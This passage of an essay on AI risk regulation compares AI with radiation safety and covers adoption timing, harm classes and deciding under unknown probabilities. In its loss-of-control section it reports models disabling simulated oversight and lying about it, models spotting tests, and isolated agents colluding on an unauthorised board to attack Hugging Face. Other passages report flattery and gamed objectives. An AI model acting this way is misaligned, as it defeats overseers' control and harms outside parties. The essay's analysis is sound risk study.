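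The decades of delay also depend on the assumption that people would discover the flaw at the same rate whether every sector uses AI or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. But we would learn little about AI in schools from 18 years in which no school used it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning, or might increase the risk.

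Private firms in the model adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A tax can correct this if regulators can set it sector by sector. Otherwise they can at least ban the technology in the most harmful sectors until the danger looks small. The model measures every disaster in lost output, so it doesn't cover extinction, which the economist Charles Jones has modelled separately.

### Learning from use

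Gans (2024) makes a different assumption about learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. His model has two periods, and a planner chooses how widely people use AI in each. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible use that the planner allows, so the planner can't discover the harm then without allowing some use.

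The earlier example fits this model if the loss of 150 is split into 75 for each period of full use. If nobody could learn anything, AI would be worth using when the chance of danger was below 13 percent. When the planner can both learn from use and withdraw AI, full use is worthwhile up to about 24 percent, ignoring discounting. Someone who expects AI to do slightly more harm than good should therefore allow it anyway, because a bad result ends the experiment and a good one leads to more use. (The January 2024 version of the paper prints the formula for this threshold with a minus sign where its own payoffs require a plus, which would give 31 percent.)

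Limited use is often best when nobody can undo adoption. If the chance of danger is 10 percent, the planner does best to start at about 69 percent of full use, which is worth 5.6, compared with 5 for full use. At 13 percent, full use breaks even, while starting at half scale is worth about 2. Between 13 percent and almost 16 percent, a planner who would otherwise reject AI should still allow some use in order to learn.

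Gans summarises the effect of learning in a table. An optimist is someone who, on present evidence, expects AI's benefits to exceed its harms, and a pessimist expects the opposite.

| How people discover harm | People can undo adoption | People cannot undo adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists faster |
| By laboratory research | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists don't change |

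*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary for general readers of the article it published in 2025, states that the precautionary argument is "turned on its head" when people can learn only from real use. This claim is too strong if adoption is irreversible, because learning then makes an optimist more cautious.

The result depends heavily on how much use it takes to discover a harm. Fisher and Hanemann made this point about land decades earlier. They agreed that irreversible development becomes more attractive when only development can reveal its consequences, but the best amount of development depends on how quickly information accumulates. In the earlier example, suppose a trial with 1 percent of users would reveal the danger and could do only 1 percent of the damage. Running the trial and then deciding about everyone else would be worth 8.96,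 almost as much as free research and much more than full deployment.

A trial keeps the possible loss this small only if the harm grows with the number of users. If the harm could spread from a single user to everyone, a trial with 1 percent of users could cause the entire loss of 150. The trial would then be worth about minus 6, because it would carry the whole risk for a hundredth of the first period's benefit. Many harms from AI in schools or offices probably grow with use, but the harm from a virus engineered with AI's help would not.

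Gans thinks laboratory research works well when conditions in the lab resemble conditions outside, as with drugs and building materials. It works less well when the effect depends on how people respond. For example, a social media algorithm can look harmless in a short test and still change how people behave after millions of them adopt it.

Testing on a small group is a middle course between full release and waiting. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator either allow an AI system's immediate release or require a trial in a "sandbox", a controlled setting, and then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a venture investor's model of a single company, reaches the compatible conclusion that a pilot is better than waiting only if its lessons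 are worth more than it costs and carry over to full-scale use.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in a model where information arrives as time passes and as a company scales up its technology. The company can increase its scale or hold it steady, but can't reduce it. It knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to gamble, either because other people would bear some of the harm or because it would receive an unusually large share of the gains.

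The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly how willing it is to take risks. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that does best in the worst case, across all the ways the company might learn and all the attitudes to risk it might have. They find that, at each date, the regulator should cap the technology's scale at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology directly, and revise the cap as its own evidence changes.

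This works because a company's mistakes under the cap tend to be on the side of caution. Suppose the regulator would allow ten million users this year and the company stops at two million. Relative to what it would lose from failure, the company stands to gain more from success than society does. If even the company prefers to hold back, it has probably seen something worrying, or thinks something worrying may soon appear, and society benefits from its restraint. If it has no such worry, it expands to the cap, which is what the regulator would have chosen.

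A tax on scale could make the company stop at two million users even when it had no bad news. The regulator would then want to waive the tax, and a company that expected a waiver would have a reason to wait for it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among the rules with the best worst-case result, the adaptive cap is the only one the regulator would always want to keep enforcing.

The model requires a regulator that can measure scale and enforce a cap on it, and a company that is no more cautious than society. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to monitor them. They also say little about what to do if a company's rivals in other countries face no cap.

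They say that the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause on training more powerful AI systems looks premature in hindsight, because such systems had not caused significant harm by June 2026 and scaling had taught people a great deal. But three years without a disaster are weak evidence against a rare one. With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, those years lower the chance of a hidden flaw only from 20 percent to about 18 percent. The point about learning is stronger, but it applies best to harms that appear soon after people start using a system.

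Slower scaling can also give people time to reduce the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if the technology may become safer over time. But Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that extra time is valuable only if safety research uses it to improve protection.

### Which case an AI release resembles

A chatbot that runs on its developer's own computers is closest to the example in which the government can undo deployment, because the developer can change or withdraw it for everyone at once. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days, after users complained that the chatbot had become too flattering. Withdrawal becomes harder once people depend on a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, many users objected, and the company soon restored the old model for paying customers.

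Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is hard to undo because anyone who has downloaded them can keep them and pass them on. A developer may also lose control of weights without meaning to publish them. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online.

Whether a developer should publish a model's weights or wait depends on how people would discover the danger. Tests before publication can show whether the model gives useful instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, so for that danger, release resembles the case in which waiting is worth 9 and deploying 5. Tests can show much less about whether easy access to the model will gradually make students worse at writing. People have to use the model to learn about that harm, so the argument for allowing some use is stronger.

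The same model may pose both dangers, so a developer can't always treat it as only one case. One solution is to run the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. In the example, a first period of reversible use followed by a decision about the second period is worth 17.5, more than either deploying irreversibly or waiting. However, hosted use won't show what people can do with the model after removing its safeguards, which they can do once they have the weights. Tests without the safeguards would have to show that.

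Hosting also makes release reversible only if the developer stays in control. The developer could not withdraw an AI system that had copied itself to other computers or could prevent people from shutting it down. If the first loss could be total, learning from use would mean learning from the catastrophe itself. Neither argument for deploying applies to dangers of this kind, and evidence about them has to come from sources other than use.

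Developers and outside testers could gather some evidence of how well tests work by recording which serious problems appeared after release and how many of them earlier tests had caught. In the example, waiting for such tests is worthwhile if they catch more than 71 percent of dangerous systems, though this threshold would change with the stakes. The record would be a poor guide to dangers that have never appeared, and it could make the tests look more reliable than they are if some AI systems recognise a test and behave better during it.

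For reversible releases, the important thing to measure is how much harm occurs before the developer notices and acts. In the example, a first loss of 15 strongly favours deployment, but a first loss above 100 favours waiting for research. The time from the first reported problem to an effective withdrawal would give some indication of this loss, especially for harms that grow quickly. Regulators could also ask a developer to show that it can withdraw a model while customers depend on it, much as nuclear operators rehearse emergencies.

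Hosted AI services whose harms appear early resemble routine radiation releases because people can correct a mistake in time, so the benefits of caution about them have to outweigh its drawbacks, as usual. People can't be sure of correcting a mistake in time with published weights or systems that might escape control, even if many earlier releases were safe.

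## Which AI harms are diffuse, catastrophic or accumulating

A single AI model can give one person bad tax advice and help another write a computer virus, so sorting harms makes more sense than sorting models. Three properties mattered for radiation and reactors: how large the loss could be, whether one cause harms many people at once, and whether society can recover. The same properties separate the main AI harms, although people dispute several entries in this table.

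| Harm | Worst loss | One cause for many victims? | Can society recover? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical or legal advice | Many separate injuries | Often, since users share a model | Yes | Diffuse |
| Unfair rejection of job applicants | Many lost jobs | Often, if employers use similar models | Yes | Diffuse |
| Fraud | Many lost savings | Sometimes | Yes | Diffuse |
| Cyberattack on power or payments | A national emergency | Yes | Usually | Borderline |
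| Engineered pandemic | Millions of deaths or more | Yes | Perhaps not | Catastrophic |
| AI systems beyond human control | Extinction, in the worst scenarios | Yes | Perhaps not | Catastrophic |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Permanent loss of say over the future | Yes | At first, but perhaps not later | Accumulating |

### Small harms among very many users

Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment for governments by more than 100 independent experts. At that scale even a very rare harm affects many people. If a chatbot had 1.2 billion weekly users, about 50% more than ChatGPT had in October 2025, and each year one user in a million died by suicide because of it, it would cause 1,200 deaths a year.

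Those deaths would be hard to detect. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, so about 108,000 of the users would die that way without the chatbot. The extra deaths would raise that number by 1.1 percent, and national suicide rates often change by more than that between years. Researchers could instead compare users with otherwise identical non-users, but they would need about 720 million people in each group, by the same method that gave 500 million for a dose of one millisievert.

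Developers have published some rates of warning signs, but not of deaths. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 percent of users in a given week, and 0.01 percent of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, 0.07 percent is 560,000 people. OpenAI also found explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in the conversations of about 0.15 percent of users, or 1.2 million people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

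These figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. More than one in a hundred American adults say in surveys that they made a suicide plan in the past year, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot they use every day. To learn whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the rate, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it.

AI developers do have some advantages over radiation regulators. A chatbot leaves a transcript, whereas a cancer carries no sign of what caused it. One family alleges that ChatGPT guided their teenage son to take his own life, and a court can read what it wrote. Developers can also run experiments that measure warning signs, which are much more common than deaths. To detect a 10 percent fall in a sign that appears in 0.07 percent of users, they would need only about 1.1 million people in each of two groups.

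OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claims that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour by 65 to 80 percent. OpenAI set that standard itself, and fewer bad responses may not mean proportionally fewer deaths. Still, a company that can measure bad responses and reduce them within months can correct mistakes much faster than the NRC.

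Whether it will want to is less clear. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to find ones that might undermine a user's own judgement. In some, Claude agreed that other people were persecuting the user, and in others it wrote personal messages that the user seemed to send word for word. The potential for such harm was severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but potential for harm became more common over time. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential, so a developer that trains its models to please users could make the problem worse. Nuclear operators don't face this difficulty, because people don't ask for higher doses of radiation.

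Bad advice is easier to study because experts can grade it. In one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 percent of medical questions. The injury rate is certainly lower, since many people ignore bad advice or would have found equally bad advice elsewhere. AI-written fraud is harder to count because victims rarely know whether a person or a model wrote the message.

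### Copies of one model make the same mistake

Cancers from radiation strike people independently, but users of one AI model share its errors. Suppose a doctor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misremembering the safe dose of a drug. Two doctors who learned it separately will both be wrong one time in a million, so a second opinion is excellent protection. If both ask the same model, and it is wrong just as often as a doctor, they will both be wrong one time in a thousand, so the second opinion adds nothing. When the model is wrong, every other doctor who asks it gets the wrong dose too.

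Checking one model's answer against a rival company's model catches fewer errors than it would if the two models erred independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. In a larger set of 349 models, on questions that mostly had more options, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Better models may therefore be less useful for checking one another.

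Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by firms that used the same job description and each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent would get no interview anywhere. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got no interview.

Some of this agreement is harmless, since firms that all judged applicants perfectly would reject the same three-quarters of them. Kim and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument by Peng and Garg that shared hiring systems can benefit applicants on average, because about as many people get jobs and those who receive offers have more firms to choose from. The harm falls on the people whom every firm rejects for the same bad reason.

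*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises this doubt more generally. Two models may agree a lot because the same questions are hard for both, so how much agreement is too much depends on the baseline. This objection is strongest for forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions are correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. But two sensible people forecasting separately would also have correlated errors, because an unexpected event makes both wrong in the same direction. The multiple-choice result is harder to dismiss, since it covers only questions that both models missed, though they could still agree because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

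A defect in a model can also spread from one use to another. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that models that produce insecure code also tend to give malicious advice on unrelated matters. They warn that when many products depend on one model, its failures may be connected.

A shared model is also easier to correct, because a developer can fix a hosted model for everyone at once, whereas 100,000 doctors with separate bad habits would need separate retraining. The total harm depends on how long the error goes unnoticed. If a model gives a wrong dose to 10,000 patients a day, a developer that finds the error after two days instead of 50 prevents 480,000 of the 500,000 wrong doses. These diffuse harms are not independent, but the loss is still bounded and society can usually correct the error.

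### Biological and cyber attacks

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so the evidence on catastrophic harms is about what AI could help someone do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, cites a test in which OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. "Uplift" studies compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. The early studies, often with few participants, found little or no effect. A later one found that models without safeguards gave substantial help.

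Uplift studies usually rely on harmless substitutes for making a weapon, since the real task could break laws or treaties. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, a RAND exercise published in 2024 in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little appreciable difference to their plans, though those models were much weaker than today's.

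Sceptics argue that equipment, restricted materials and laboratory skill are still serious obstacles. In an event tree with invented figures, a group might have a 10 percent chance of acquiring the knowledge to make a weapon, a 10 percent chance of obtaining the materials and a 10 percent chance of carrying out the work. Its chance of success is one in 1,000. If AI raises the chance of acquiring the knowledge to 90 percent and changes nothing else, the chance of success becomes nine in 1,000. The other obstacles still stop most groups, but the risk is nine times higher.

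In 2025 several developers took precautions without waiting for proof. OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as able to "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", though it acknowledged that it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model was dangerous. Google DeepMind added protections after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk. These were precautionary defaults, not estimates that a novice could make a weapon.

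The companies made stronger claims in 2026. In June, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It had first treated a model as "High", the level below, only seven months earlier.

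A threshold finding describes what a model can do, but the damage also depends on who gets access and how well others defend themselves. OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra's full cyber abilities. Scepticism is reasonable, because these companies grade their own products and a claim of dangerous power is also good advertising. But the findings led OpenAI to restrict a product it wanted to sell, so advertising is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

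Criminals and state-linked hackers already use AI in real attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a recent 87 percent rise in ransomware and other destructive attacks. AI was probably a secondary cause, and better detection may explain some of the rise. AI has mostly made existing methods faster and cheaper, and defenders use the same tools to find and fix weaknesses. Most of the resulting losses are diffuse, like those from other crime. An attack that shut down a national power grid for weeks would be much closer to a catastrophe, although engineers could eventually restore the power.

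### Loss of control and the Hugging Face incident

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. The systems would need the ability to evade human control, a tendency to use that ability, and an environment that allowed it. In laboratory tests, models that researchers told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Models have also become better at recognising tests, so good behaviour in a test is less reassuring than it was.

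The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nevertheless concludes that current systems lack the abilities that loss of control would require, partly because they fail at long tasks. That conclusion looks dated after an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

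If each agent had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of joining such an attack, only about one of the 1,200 would have joined. Their behaviour must have had shared causes, just as one flood can disable both of a reactor's generators. Giving every copy of a model the same barrier therefore protects less than the number of barriers suggests.

OpenAI was also slow to identify its own agents as the likely attackers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company reached that conclusion on the 20th. A developer that relies on withdrawing a dangerous system would have to act much sooner if the harm were spreading.

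The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to gain power. OpenAI had set them a hacking task and was able to contain them afterwards. Still, the confinement failed, and agents with a more harmful goal would have had the same opportunity, even if a sceptic is right to see only badly confined software that did too much of what its developer asked.

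Some experts consider human extinction from AI plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### Harms that build up

Radiation specialists add up small harms to find the total. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that small AI harms could together do much more damage than their sum. She distinguishes decisive risks, which are abrupt events that cause extinction or permanent decline, from accumulative risks, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

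In her example, set in 2040, faked evidence has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and hackers use networks of household devices to attack power grids. Surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might manage any one of these problems alone. She compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

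A model with invented numbers shows how this differs from LNT. Suppose AI does three units of damage to a society's institutions each year, people can repair two, and society collapses when ten units have built up. Society would then collapse after ten years. If a government cuts the damage by a third, to two units a year, society never collapses, whereas under LNT, cutting a radiation dose by a third prevents only a third of the cancers. Until the collapse, an analyst who looked at each year separately would see only modest, mostly repairable harm.

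Accumulating harm fits neither the diffuse nor the catastrophic class. Someone assessing each harm separately might reasonably find it too small to justify a costly precaution, yet the total could still be ruinous. But nobody knows how quickly real societies repair such damage, or whether they collapse beyond some point.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a path to catastrophe that needs no trigger. Their argument is roughly this:

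1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work.
2. AI may come to do most of that work better or more cheaply. Firms and governments that keep relying on people will then lose out to those that don't.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has little incentive to protect its citizens' representation.
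4. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.
5. People eventually lose the power to command resources or influence events, and with it the means of reversing the change.

Many of the steps toward disempowerment could look like improvements when people take them. For example, if a firm replaces its accountants with software, its customers may pay less. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

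*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that economic growth does not protect people whom AI can outbid for resources they need, even if a tiny fraction of a vast AI economy's output could support everyone. This holds only if AI systems, or their owners, want those resources and care little about everyone else.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) answers that humans will still be able to vote, regulate AI and redistribute its profits. Kulveit and colleagues would expect votes to count for less once governments no longer depend on workers. Countries with large oil revenues provide a rough test. Saudi Arabia holds no national elections, but Norway was a democracy when it found oil and remains one. Democracy can therefore last when a government is financially independent of its citizens, at least where it is already strong.

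Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both scenarios leave out serious resistance. In them, every reaction to AI makes matters worse, whereas real people organise and force governments to change course. In the model with ten units of damage, people would then repair more as the damage grows, so the total might level off before the collapse.

This is a strong objection, and it fits the history of earlier technologies. However, a strike works only while employers need workers, so people would have to react before losing much of their influence. Jedlička doesn't expect the reaction to be harmless either, and thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause severe social conflict.

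According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent, meaning that people lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. Depending on AI does not meet that standard by itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI, much as airline passengers reach their destination without flying the plane.

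There is little evidence yet that the process Kulveit and colleagues describe has begun. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites American and Danish studies that found no effect of AI on overall employment, and others that found falling employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI. The share of American national income that goes to workers has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. A steep, lasting fall in that share would be better evidence for their argument than any count of chatbot incidents, but it might come too late to be a useful warning.

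### Whether data can reveal the tail

Wheatley and colleagues could fit a formula to dozens of costly reactor accidents, but AI has no comparable record of large losses. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and four years without an AI catastrophe rule out only a yearly risk above about 53 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The track record of the 2022 systems is also poor evidence about the risk from those of 2026.

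Data on small AI harms can't make up for the lack of data on AI catastrophes. The reactor formula assumes that similar processes produce small and large accidents. Bad medical advice and an engineered pandemic would come about in different ways, so a record of a million cases of bad advice would be almost useless for estimating the chance of a pandemic.

Carpenter and colleagues contrast AI with medicines. A regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is, and needs only to learn how often the drug causes it. Some of the possible disasters from advanced AI may be ones that nobody has imagined. An estimate based only on past events would in effect assign zero probability to these disasters and to every imagined disaster that has not yet happened.

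They propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurers then estimate each scenario's probability and cost, repeating the process as knowledge improves. Terrorism insurance provides a precedent. In 2024 an American government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Writing detailed scenarios could also reduce excessive fear, because some frightening ones look implausible once someone has to specify each step. But the probabilities would still be expert judgements, and nobody could check those for the worst cases.

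Reactor engineers would build event trees instead. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They think event trees fit AI poorly without major changes. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, although they have missed some important ones. A general-purpose AI system has far more uses, and its mistakes can look like correct answers. The European Union asks developers for "state of the art" risk modelling in its code of practice, but Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what that is.

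Incidents could supply figures for some branches of a tree. The Hugging Face attack is one case in which isolation failed, but to calculate a failure rate, analysts would need to know how many similar tests stayed contained. Developers could publish that number.

Cyberattacks are the most promising place to start, because analysts already estimate how often attackers strike, how often they succeed and what each success costs. But analysts assume that the attackers are human and that their abilities change slowly. An insurer could use the existing figures to calculate the losses if AI made attacks ten times as frequent, but nobody has measured whether AI increases attacks by that much.

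## Deciding when the probability of catastrophe is unknown

Insurers can start estimating the risk of cyberattacks from the record of past attacks, but there is no such record for an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI. The argument against caution about low-dose radiation depends on having evidence that limits how wrong a cautious estimate can be, and such evidence seems most clearly lacking for AI catastrophe.

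LNT is closer to filling a gap in the evidence than to leaping beyond it, though people often describe it as a leap. Studies of bomb survivors and nuclear workers show roughly what happens at 100 millisieverts and above, and an extra dose of zero brings no extra risk. One millisievert lies between these points. The true curve may run above or below the straight line, but only by a limited amount. If a million people each receive a millisievert, plausible estimates of the resulting deaths run from zero to about 360, which is based on the upper end of the range for workers with low doses.

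The recorded harms from AI are all small compared with a catastrophe, so any estimate of catastrophic risk has to extrapolate from them without data on catastrophes to constrain it. This makes it harder to justify any particular precaution, because a regulator who can't say how much harm a rule prevents can't show that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

Wide disagreement also makes the average estimate more alarming. Suppose four equally credible studies put the deaths from a millisievert at 0, 50, 100 and 200. Their average is about 88, and dropping the highest one lowers it to 50. Now suppose four equally credible experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. The average is 2.8 percent, and dropping the highest lowers it to 0.4 percent. Someone who uses expected value should therefore be more cautious when estimates differ by factors of ten, but only if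 the highest estimate is credible enough to include.

### Estimates of AI catastrophe

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents were asked about the same outcomes resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent. About 15 percent of the people invited took part.

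*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks exploring why they disagreed. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Neither group had changed its estimate much.

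The institute had also run a forecasting tournament in 2022, which Karger and colleagues reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. They exchanged arguments for months and could win prizes.

| Date | Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Extinction or similar loss of power | 5 or 10 percent, depending on wording |
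| Spring 2023 | 11 people worried about AI | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20 percent |
| Spring 2023 | 11 sceptics | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12 percent |
| 2022 | AI specialists in the tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3 percent |
| 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38 percent |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | Extinction or similar loss of power | 5 or 10 percent, depending on wording |

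All these people answered before the models and incidents of 2025 and 2026, which might have moved them in either direction.

Writers on AI policy sometimes make the surveys look more alarming than they are. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) write that over a third of AI researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and that "these respondents" put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10 percent or higher. Their footnotes cite a different survey for each claim, so the 10 percent figure did not come from that third. In the Lawfare article *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) reports that a majority of AI experts give at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or its equivalent. In the 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents did so, depending on the question.

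The wording of a question can matter far more than that. As part of the tournament research, the institute asked college graduates for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5 percent. When others saw examples of very unlikely events and answered in the form "one in X", the median was about one in 30 million. Specialists are presumably less suggestible, but the figures in the table are still too imprecise for a second digit to be meaningful.

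The superforecasters have also misjudged AI progress. In 2022 they gave about a 2 percent chance that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave about 9 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated the speed of progress, but a forecaster who made that mistake could still be right that extinction is unlikely.

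### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares these estimates with forecasts that have a firmer basis. A car insurer has a record of similar events, and an astronomer who predicts asteroid impacts has a theory of how asteroids move. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI have neither basis and are therefore personal judgements, and that a government owes people better reasons for limiting their freedom.

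They also doubt that skill at forecasting events like elections carries over to forecasting extinction. A forecaster who predicts hundreds of elections builds up a record that others can check. If one person puts the chance of extinction this century at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 1,000, decades without an extinction will provide almost no evidence about which estimate is more accurate.

Tokson replies that the estimates do have precedents if one breaks the catastrophe into three steps and estimates the chance of each. The first step is that researchers build AI more capable than people, and machines already surpass people in some fields. The second is that such a system pursues the wrong goals, as some existing systems have, including one that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it. The third is that humanity then dies out, as many species have because of people or invasive animals.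 Multiplying the three probabilities gives the probability of the catastrophe.

The method is sound, but the precedents don't narrow the estimate much. If a reasonable person could put each part anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, the product could be anywhere from 0.1 to 73 percent, a range as wide as the disagreement the method was supposed to settle.

Tokson's other point is stronger. Leaving a risk out of a calculation because nobody can quantify it amounts to treating its probability as zero. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, gives the example of the NRC, which refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk. The commission presumably thought an attack was possible, but a reader who added up the listed harms would in effect have assumed that one would never happen.

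In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor favour responding to AI risk with measures that help whichever forecast is right, such as making society more resilient and collecting better evidence. So the disagreement is mainly about costly restrictions, which would be worthwhile at some of the probabilities in the table but not others.

### Four rules for choosing

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they can't. Sunstein (2024), in *‘We simply do not know’*, adds the intermediate case of bounded uncertainty, where a probability lies within a known range but nobody can say where. The probability of harm from a millisievert of radiation lies within a narrow range. Sunstein asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and thinks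 there is no basis for an answer.

The rules below differ in how they deal with such cases.

Calculating an expected value requires a probability for every outcome. Someone who has none could treat all the outcomes as equally likely, but the result depends on how they list them. The chance of catastrophe is 50 percent if the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but 67 percent if it is "pandemic", "loss of control" and "no catastrophe". A better method is to find the break-even probability, at which the precaution is just worth its cost, and then check whether the plausible range lies above or below it. Sunstein imagines a rule that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should adopt it even if they have no idea where in that range the benefits fall.

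**Maximin** is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) illustrates it with a choice between two options. Under the first, you will either receive $100 or be shot. Under the second, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, the second option seems sensible. But under maximin you would still choose it if the chance of being shot were one in a billion and the larger prize were a cure for cancer.

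**Gardiner's version** therefore restricts maximin to particular situations. He takes three of his conditions from John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, and adds the last himself:

1. The people choosing have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.
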